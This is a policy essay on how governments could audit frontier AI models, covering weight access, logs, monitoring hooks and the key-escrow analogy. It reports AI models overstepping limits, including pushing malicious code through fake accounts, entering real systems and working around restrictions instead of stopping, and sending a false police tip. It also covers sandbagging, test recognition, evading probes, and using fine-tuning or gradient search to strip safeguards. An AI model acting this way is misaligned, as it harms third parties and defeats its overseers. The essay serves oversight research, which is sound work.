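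*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that audits need more than outside testing. Outside testers can prove that a model has a flaw by getting a dangerous answer, but they can't prove that it has none, however many harmless answers they get. A developer who learns the test questions can also train the model to pass. In addition, outside testers see only the combined output of the model and the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, they may not be able to tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. The difference matters because a thief who stole the model's weights could run it without the filter.

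Google told the EU in 2021, while lobbying on the AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

### Retraining a model to find its full abilities

Developers try to train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge behind a refused answer often remains in the weights. Fine-tuning, which is brief further training on selected examples, can make that knowledge accessible again. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safeguards. Testing through an ordinary account shows only whether the model refuses, but an evaluator who can fine-tune a test version can also measure what the model would do for someone who stole the weights or downloaded them after the developer published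 them.

White-box access also makes it easier to find inputs that defeat the safeguards of an unaltered model. The evaluator can calculate the gradient, which indicates how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use it to search for wording that produces a forbidden answer. Some of the resulting prompts look like nonsense, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. Outsiders can partly make up for their lack of access by developing attacks on models with public weights and then trying them on closed ones. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way. But if a borrowed attack fails, that is only weak evidence that an attack designed for the closed model would fail too.

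Retraining is especially useful when a model performs worse on tests than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. In an auditing game reported in December 2025, one team hid models' abilities and another tried to expose them. Only retraining on the same kind of task reliably restored the hidden performance. Attempts to detect sandbagging also flagged models that were hiding nothing. These results support Casper and colleagues, but to use retraining, the inspector has to suspect a particular ability and have good examples of it. Good examples of some abilities, such as weapons design, are dangerous to collect.

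### Reading internal states

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to illustrate the value of access to a model's internal states. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to conservatives and liberals. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect and compare answers, but white-box access also allows the auditor to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the user's politics from the model's internal states. If no probe does better than chance, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander to either side.

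Internal evidence matters most for claims that something is absent. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that a model that hides a goal during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to measure bias or show that a capability is present, but they want evidence from inside the model for hidden goals and deception. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

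Even a probe this good would be hard to use on a large scale. If a model gave a million answers, 100 of them deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of those but would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Probes also do worse in unfamiliar conditions, as Goyal and colleagues found with their lie detectors. Other researchers have fine-tuned models to evade probes that were not used in the training.

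Seth and Sankarapu also describe a blind contest in which several teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Teams with tools for reading internal states did clearly better than a team without access to the data. The comparison doesn't show how much of their advantage came from the tools rather than the data.

### Recognising a test

A model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test. This possibility complicated a 2026 investigation by the UK's AI Security Institute. In an exercise, the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected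 real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Better training may have improved them, or they may have behaved well because they detected that they were being tested. In the second case, their good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

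An evaluator with access to a model's internal states can compare those states in obvious tests with those in ordinary use, look for a pattern that marks the difference, suppress that pattern and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour probably depended in part on recognising the test. The result would not be conclusive, because suppressing the pattern might disrupt the model in other ways. Anthropic has complete access to its own models, yet its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

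### What a deposited copy would add

None of these techniques requires the state to hold the weights, since evaluators can work through a special API or on the developer's premises. A deposited copy would mainly let its holder repeat tests without the developer knowing. It would also preserve old versions of the model, but the state could also achieve this by ordering the developer to keep them, provided the developer obeyed.

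### What METR saw at Anthropic

Some of the most useful evidence is in a developer's files and what its staff know. Casper and colleagues argue that internal test results help auditors choose tests the developer has not run, and internal reports show how the developer responded to problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has provided the best evidence for this argument through its work on Anthropic.

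METR's normal evaluations are much more limited. When it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, METR (2026) had API access for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary.

In October 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, based on the report's internal version. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training.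 Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

METR went further in a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks on it. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

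METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty was large, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The scores of unreleased models made it hard to deny that AI progress was accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

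Anthropic's private report was also less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

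METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November alongside the assessment, concluded that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. The private evidence made METR less confident in the company's monitoring and suggested that a warning may have been due months earlier, but it did not overturn Anthropic's overall verdict in either review.

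The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted but not what it was. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

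All of this access was voluntary, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. In October the company extended it, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access". The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot block publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the company compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its inspectors, Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement.

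Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all cooperated in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A legal duty to give access would therefore be most useful when a company refuses to take part or declines a particular request. A government could also read the evidence that METR had to leave out of its report, and act on it without publishing it.

### What the logs could have revealed

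After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the three outside investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance. A legal right to the logs would have let them follow the agents' actions wherever they led and look for related incidents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president said that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what AI systems had done. Access to the logs after the break-in would have met that need better, but it would not have prevented the break-in.

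The Anthropic incidents raise a different problem, because for some time the company itself did not know about them. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff came across them in August while collecting material to share with METR.

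Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four cases and no others that were as serious.

A month later the company disclosed further incidents in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

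In one of these incidents, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (October 2026).

Anthropic had the transcripts of the January break-in all along but had not searched its records thoroughly enough to find them. An inspector entitled to request records of known incidents would not have known to ask for these. Only someone who searched everything could have found them sooner, and a government would need its own AI models to read that many records. It would take fewer resources to require developers to search their logs and report what they find, and to let inspectors check samples. The fourth case suggests that the prospect of outside review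 already helps, since Anthropic noticed the missing transcripts while preparing to share them.

A monitoring hook could have worked faster than a search of old logs, and with a remote stop it might have halted a model during an incident. But it would first have had to detect a problem, and much of the models' activity in the four break-ins would have looked normal because they were supposed to be attacking computers. The useful warning sign was a connection to the real internet, which a developer can block or monitor without giving the state a permanent link.

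### Limits of inspection

Inspection takes a lot of skilled work. METR's eleven-week assessment of one question at one company required the equivalent of more than 27 weeks of one person's time, and even the EU's evaluation unit has only a few dozen staff. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

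The results also go out of date quickly. By the time METR published its October review of Anthropic's July models, the company had already produced Mythos 5.1. A developer can change a model's instructions and filters from one week to the next, and can retrain the model itself, so a finding strictly applies only to the version the inspector saw.

Researchers have not agreed on a method for interpreting internal states. One popular technique, the sparse autoencoder, is meant to break them down into recognisable concepts, but Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which it did worse than simple probes on practical tasks. They conclude that such methods are necessary for checking claims about hidden goals but not yet mature enough to do so on their own. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can hide some capabilities so well that even an inspector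 with the weights could not feasibly find them.

These limits weaken the case for demanding model weights more than the case for demanding documents. METR's most useful findings came from reports, test scores and conversations, which an experienced evaluator can understand without new methods for interpreting neural networks.

### Would published reports and whistleblowers be enough?

Opponents of mandated access can reply that the public already learns most of what it needs. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages and contained several embarrassing admissions. One was that a gap in the company's safety filters went unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists others, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a training run that directly trained a model on misaligned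 behaviour. If a company leaves out something important, an employee can reveal it.

This reply is convincing for problems that a company already knows about, but less so for checking how the company describes them. Anthropic published an unusual amount, yet the examples and estimates it withheld from the public still changed how METR judged Anthropic's monitoring and the speed of its research. Outside review can also improve a published report. In the spring of 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, then received and reviewed a revised version.

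Reports and whistleblowers can reveal only what someone at the company has noticed. No Anthropic employee could have warned the public about the January break-in before August, unless someone had already found it and kept quiet. A whistleblower also cannot enable outsiders to retrain a model or run new tests on it.

Existing government powers may be enough to obtain some of the information that outside testing misses. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the full METR assessment without a permanent system of access. A subpoena would not help with questions that require experiments on the model.

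Most questions that an overseer might ask therefore need something less than a copy of the weights:

| Question | Least access that helps to answer it | How far it answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system treat groups of people differently? | Black-box access with many queries | Well |
| Will the released model help with an attack? | Black-box access | Can prove that it will, but not that it won't |
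| What could the model do without its safeguards? | Permission to retrain a test version on the developer's servers | Well, for abilities the inspector knows to look for |
| Does the model behave well only because it recognises the test? | Internal states, through a special API or on site | Partly |
| Is the model free of hidden goals? | Internal states and training data | No method settles this yet |
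| Are the developer's safety claims justified? | Internal documents and interviews | Well, if the developer cannot choose which documents to show |
| How fast are unreleased models improving? | Internal test scores and research data | Roughly, and only for a short time |
| What did an agent do in a known incident? | Logs of that incident, on request | Well, if the logs are complete |
| Have any incidents gone unnoticed? | A search of all relevant logs by the developer, with outside checks | Depends on the quality of the search |
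| What could an old, deleted version do? | A preserved copy, which can stay with the developer | Well, if the developer really kept it |

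## Does the security case against key escrow carry over to model weights?

An overseer could answer most questions about a model without its own copy of the weights, but governments may want one anyway. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the US government demand weights, and the EU's regulation does not rule out taking a copy away. Critics compare such demands with the Clipper chip of 1993. National Law Review, for example, applies the chip's lesson to the Pentagon's demand in February 2026 that Anthropic remove Claude's safeguards for military use. But removing safeguards changes a model, whereas an inspector can examine weights without changing anything for other users. The cryptographers' case against escrow also rests on several premises, some of which apply to weights much better than others.

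### No cipher to break

A state that wants to read end-to-end encrypted messages needs someone to add a new means of access, usually to software that everyone uses. An AI developer already holds its weights in usable form, because it runs the model every day. Inspectors who work on the developer's servers can use the same tools as its engineers, without changing the product that customers use.

Several objections from the encryption debate are therefore much weaker when applied to model weights. The loss of forward secrecy matters little, because weights do not record customers' conversations, although a model can sometimes reproduce fragments of its training data. An inspection also does not require a company to deceive its users about who is listening, as the silent participant proposal would have.

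A permanent government connection to a developer's servers could become a target for attackers, even if it reached nothing that the developer's own staff could not already reach. US wiretap systems were breached even though phone companies could already listen to ordinary calls. The risk is lower if inspectors work under the controls that already apply to employees.

### A few dozen companies

Susan Landau's objection that constant use of an access key invites mistakes is much weaker for model weights, because access could be much less frequent. The escrow system of the 1990s would have had to serve police forces everywhere at any hour. The EU's first information requests went to more than 30 AI companies, and an evaluator might need a particular model's weights for only a few weeks around its release. Whoever held a copy could keep it offline for the rest of the year and take days to check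 a request, which an escrow agent could not have done.

The commercial objection that helped end key escrow is also weaker for model weights. Foreign customers did not want encryption that the US government could unlock. Inspecting weights does not let anyone read a customer's messages, so customers have less reason to leave. Those who do want to leave have alternatives. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report on Chinese AI that Chinese models with downloadable weights were already widely used across the American economy. Some customers might switch if they feared that safety inspections would turn into surveillance.

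The drawback of having only a few companies to supervise is that each theft would be worth more. A stolen Clipper unit key would let a thief decrypt calls from one phone, while a stolen set of frontier weights would give the thief one of the world's most capable models. A government depository holding every leading developer's weights could lose all of them in a single breach.

### Examiners in banks and nuclear plants

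Key escrow would have affected millions of people who were not suspected of anything, whereas inspections of model weights affect companies whose products could harm others. Governments have long inspected such companies from the inside. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing teams of federal examiners at the developers of the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. It bases this proposal on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, also wants government examiners to check whether developers meet binding standards.

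Federal examiners work year-round on the premises of the largest US banks. They can read any of a bank's records and order it to correct problems, and the law treats their findings as confidential. They check that the bank's money is there without taking custody of it.

This access did not prevent Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not made it act quickly enough to fix the ones they identified. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed.

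Bank supervision also shows that intruders can get a company's information from its regulator. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that intruders had got into its email. The messages included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had been reading the emails of about a hundred officials for more than a year.

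The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. Federal rules require the operator to give them an office and immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, which resembles the EU's standard for AI evaluators. Plant staff must not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. The commission also limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they oversee.

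In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The corrosion had developed over several years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The commission had also let the operator postpone a safety inspection, and its inspector general concluded that a desire to limit the operator's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

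In both cases the inspectors had enough access, but the regulator failed to recognise the danger or act on it in time. This agrees with *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), which studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including those for nuclear and chemical plants. It found that such systems need a capable regulator, clear requirements, checks on compliance and the power to enforce, and that security suffers when any of these is weak. Its model of a government-enforced system for AI includes in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports and test attacks by government specialists, none of which requires the government to hold the weights.

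AI inspectors would create one risk that has no close equivalent in banking. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, points out that weights can stay on a few guarded servers, whereas the techniques behind a model are also in documents, conversations and people's heads. Its main recommendation is to divide this knowledge so that few people know all of it. A resident inspector with full access would be an exception, and could later take the knowledge to another employer. On-site inspection therefore protects the weights better than it protects the developer's methods.

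### After a theft

When a thief steals an escrowed key, its owner can replace it, which protects later conversations but not those the thief has already recorded. A developer whose weights are stolen can train a new model, but the stolen one will still work. A small criminal group might lack the computing power to run it, but a major state would not.

The closest precedent for a government losing model weights is probably the theft of hacking tools from the NSA. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the tools in 2016. In May 2017, attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in Britain. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, which protected the computers that had it installed. There is no comparable fix for a stolen model, although defenders can repair some of the flaws it might exploit.

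A thief can also remove a model's safeguards, a danger that escrowed keys don't pose. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share weights, so someone who stole the weights of the public product would also have the restricted one.

### How each custodian adds to the risk

Every complete copy of the weights gives thieves another chance to steal them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of having its weights stolen, and that each added custodian has a 3 per cent chance of having its copy stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9 per cent, with one custodian. With five custodians, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97⁵, or about 15.8 per cent.

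A developer could reduce this risk by encrypting the weights and dividing the decryption key into three shares, so that any two can rebuild the key but one alone is useless. A thief would have to breach at least two of the three holders. The chance of breaching exactly two is 3 × 0.03² × 0.97 and the chance of breaching all three is 0.03³, which together come to about 0.26 per cent.

| Who holds the weights (invented figures) | Yearly chance that a thief gets a usable copy |
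|---|---|
| Developer only | 2% |
| Developer and one custodian with a full copy | 4.9% |
| Developer and five custodians with full copies | 15.8% |
| Developer and three shareholders, any two of whom can open the copy | About 2.3% |

The assumption of independence matters most for the split copy. If the three shareholders all used the same software, a single flaw might let a thief break into all of them. If the yearly chance of this were 1 per cent, it would be almost four times the 0.26 per cent in the calculation. If the holders of complete copies shared a flaw, thefts would tend to happen together. There would then be fewer years with at least one theft, and a thief who took several copies would gain little more than from taking one.

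Splitting protects only stored weights. To run or retrain the model, the holder has to bring the shares together, decrypt the file and load the weights onto chips. Clipper's split keys had the same limitation. Some cryptographic methods can compute with data that stays divided, but they are very slow for large models. A split copy is useful as a sealed backup of an old model, but splitting would give little protection to a copy that evaluators use every week.

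The risk a custodian adds also depends on how secure it is. A single custodian with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, instead of 3 per cent, would raise the total risk from 2 per cent to only about 2.1 per cent. A supporter of deposits could reasonably argue that a military-grade government facility would be safer than the developer.

### How secure are weights now?

The usual measure is the set of five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in the 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, one co-author's company, the report identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one.

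| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who spend limited effort on one target |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and ordinary insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

In early December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at level 3 or just below it, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

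Anthropic's own report from August points in the same direction, though. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said its protections were designed against criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not against highly skilled insiders or state attackers, whom it said no frontier developer could yet withstand. It also expected the problem to get harder, because developers keep adding data centres with uneven security and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as companies make it harder to copy a model's abilities through its answers.

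In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian company, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the attempt was part of a bug-hunting programme. Breaking into a company's network does not necessarily give an intruder access to its weights, which usually have extra protection. Anthropic, for example, requires two people to approve access to weights and limits how much data can leave its systems. Escrow would require an exception to that limit every time the company deposited a new model.

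No comparable public rating exists for the agencies that might hold deposited weights. Evidence about government networks in general is not reassuring. Besides the FBI and bank regulator breaches, Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026) relays an Associated Press report that Mythos found flaws in highly sensitive government systems during a test. The test was meant to find such flaws, and the government may since have fixed them. But an agency that wanted to keep frontier weights could not cite its classified network as proof that they would be safe.

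Much better protection appears to be possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that a data centre meeting level 5 could be built with existing technology. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines this level as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber organisations. RAND's design strictly separates the parts of the system and uses some one-way data connections. The centre would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would suit standard tests of a finished model better than experiments in which evaluators keep changing the model.

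State involvement could make weights safer or less safe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that companies may be unable to adopt some of the strongest protections, such as government-standard vetting of staff, without the state's help. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could do much more and should be required to, although ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that stronger security could cost them a great deal. A government can require and support better security without receiving the weights.

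### Do stolen weights lose their value?

Supporters of deposits can reply that stolen weights soon become outdated. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) puts the best downloadable model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI calculates an average gap of four months since January 2026. A model stolen in January may therefore be matched by a free one in May, after which the stolen copy gives a criminal or spy little that they could not download.

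The cost of training also falls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing power its developer used. Stealing the model would then save the rival much less than stealing it at release.

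But the estimates of a three- or four-month gap may be too low for some uses. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, intentionally or not, so the private results may be closer to the real gap. Epoch AI's "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026) also found a longer delay in cybersecurity than the general average.

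Even three months can matter a great deal. When a developer finds that a new model is unusually good at attacking computers, it can give defenders early access so they can repair their systems before others have the same ability. Anthropic did this with Mythos. A thief who obtained the weights during this period could attack before the repairs were ready. Raschka also compared only released models. Governments may want to inspect the weights of some models still under development, which would be further ahead of anything downloadable.

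The gap depends partly on how easily others can copy American models. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress relied on abilities extracted from American models. If developers get better at preventing such extraction, downloadable models may fall further behind, and stolen weights would stay valuable for longer. A stolen model can also reveal some of the techniques used to build it, which may remain useful after the model is obsolete.

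Finally, a standing depository would stay valuable even as each model in it lost value, because developers would keep delivering new ones. Falling value is a much better argument for a depository that accepts only old models. Once downloadable models had overtaken a retired model, stealing it would do relatively little harm, though someone could still use it to study the weaknesses of a similarly trained successor.

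### Which access the escrow argument rules out

The security case against key escrow applies most strongly to a standing deposit of current weights with several custodians. Each custodian would need protection against the most capable states, and a single failure could cause an irreversible loss. Even a modest extra risk would be hard to justify because the benefit would be small: evaluators can already do most of the same work on the developer's servers.

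A deposit of weights with a single custodian is harder to argue against, because a level 5 facility might add very little risk. But a government that wants such a deposit should first show that the facility exists and has withstood independent attempts to break in. It should also identify a test that it cannot run at the developer's premises. The best candidate is a test that must be kept secret from the developer, since a developer may see what evaluators do on its own servers. However, switching off part of the developer's logging would provide much of that secrecy without a second copy of the weights.

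Temporary copies fall in between. At the invented rate of 3 per cent a year, a custodian that held the weights for one month would add a risk of about 0.25 per cent, if the risk were spread evenly over the year. The real figure could be higher because moving the weights creates its own risks, and the one-month estimate would not apply if the custodian failed to delete its copy. The European Commission could avoid most of this risk by stating that "access to model weights" means access on the developer's servers.

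The escrow argument does not rule out inspection on the developer's premises, tests through a special API, or retraining a test version that never leaves the developer's servers. These still require trustworthy inspectors and well-protected accounts, and secure rooms and enclaves could reduce the remaining risk. The argument also does not rule out sealed, split backups of retired models, to be opened only for a serious investigation.

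## What do access to logs and built-in monitoring put at risk?

A model's logs, unlike its weights, can reveal a user's illness, divorce or legal trouble, as well as business secrets. Samsung restricted its employees' use of chatbots in 2023 after some of them pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT.

Reading logs is the form of access most like wiretapping, but it can reach further back in time. A wiretap order covers calls made after a judge signs it, whereas a demand for logs can cover conversations from long before anyone suspected the user. The risk depends heavily on how many people a demand covers. Police may want one suspect's records under a warrant, a regulator may want statistics or reports of flagged incidents, and an intelligence agency may want permanent access to all logs.

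### Warrants and court orders

Governments have made few requests about individual suspects. OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and disclosed information about 132 accounts. Such requests add little risk because the company already holds the records and its staff can check each demand before answering it.

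Investigators can also use a warrant to identify an unknown user from the text of their prompts. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported what it called the first known US warrant for ChatGPT user data. The suspected administrator of a child abuse website had shared some of his ChatGPT prompts with an undercover agent, and investigators asked OpenAI who had typed them. To find that person, a company may have to search the records of many innocent users, although it hands over only the match.

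The largest known demand for AI logs came from a private lawsuit. The *New York Times* is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would normally have deleted within 30 days, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order did not cover Enterprise customers or those whose contracts barred OpenAI from retaining data. When the duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September, OpenAI had been accumulating these records for more than four months.

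The newspaper then asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. In November OpenAI resisted handing over the full sample, arguing that almost all of it had nothing to do with the case. The magistrate judge ordered disclosure with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about wiretaps, but Stein found the comparison weak because ChatGPT's users had given their words to the company voluntarily, whereas people on a tapped phone do not know they are being recorded.

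The distinction is sound but limited. Few users expect a newspaper's lawyers to read their chats, and removing users' names does not fully protect them. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. The court limited this danger by restricting who could see the sample. A government that collected logs with the names removed would need similar restrictions.

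### A duty to report dangerous users

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over messages about violence. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent threat. OpenAI later found that the attacker had opened a second account.

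Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives, and the government considered making such reports to the police compulsory. OpenAI loosened its criteria so it could alert the police even if a user had not mentioned a target, a method and a time.

Standing government access would have added little in this case. OpenAI's monitoring had worked, but the company did not pass on the result. A legal duty to report could address that without letting officials search anybody's conversations.

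But the threshold for reporting is hard to set. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Violent threats are presumably rarer, but they too are mixed with fiction, jokes and anger. If companies face penalties only for missing a dangerous user, they will tend to report too many people, and police could end up with files on many who are harmless. Some users would also stop confiding in a chatbot, including some who might have been persuaded to seek help.

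Statistics carry much less risk. A regulator could require companies to publish how many accounts they ban for planning violence and how many they refer to the police, without seeing any conversations.

Permanent access to everything would be far more dangerous than any of these measures. The American wiretap law requires a new legal authorisation and an employee's action for each wiretap. An open feed of logs would lack both safeguards unless lawmakers added them, and an intruder could read the conversations of millions of people. The government's searches would also be valuable to an intruder because they would show whom the government suspected, much like the surveillance information that Salt Typhoon copied. Investigators of a known incident usually need only the logs of that incident.

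### Where a monitoring hook could sit

A hook on the developer's servers could give access to the most information, because prompts and answers pass through those servers in readable form. It could also allow precise action, such as suspending one account without affecting others.

Cloud providers, which rent computing power to developers and other companies, see less of the content, but they know who pays, how many chips each customer uses and how heavily. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large models. Such checks resemble a bank's duty to know its customers and require no new technology in the chips. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* recommends customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers and better cloud monitoring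 instead of location tracking. However, customers can hide behind shell companies, and cloud checks miss smuggled chips used in private data centres.

With confidential computing, the chip keeps a customer's data encrypted so that the provider's staff can't read it. Without this protection, the provider may be able to read the data, and an intruder who controlled the provider's systems might be able to copy the weights of any model running there.

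A monitoring mechanism built into the chip could work wherever the chip went, even where neither the developer nor a cloud provider would cooperate. Its risks would depend on whether it could only send reports or also stop the chip.

| Where the hook sits | What it can observe | What it can stop | What an intruder in control of it would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Prompts, answers and agents' actions | One account, one model or the whole service | Live conversations, and the power to cut off users |
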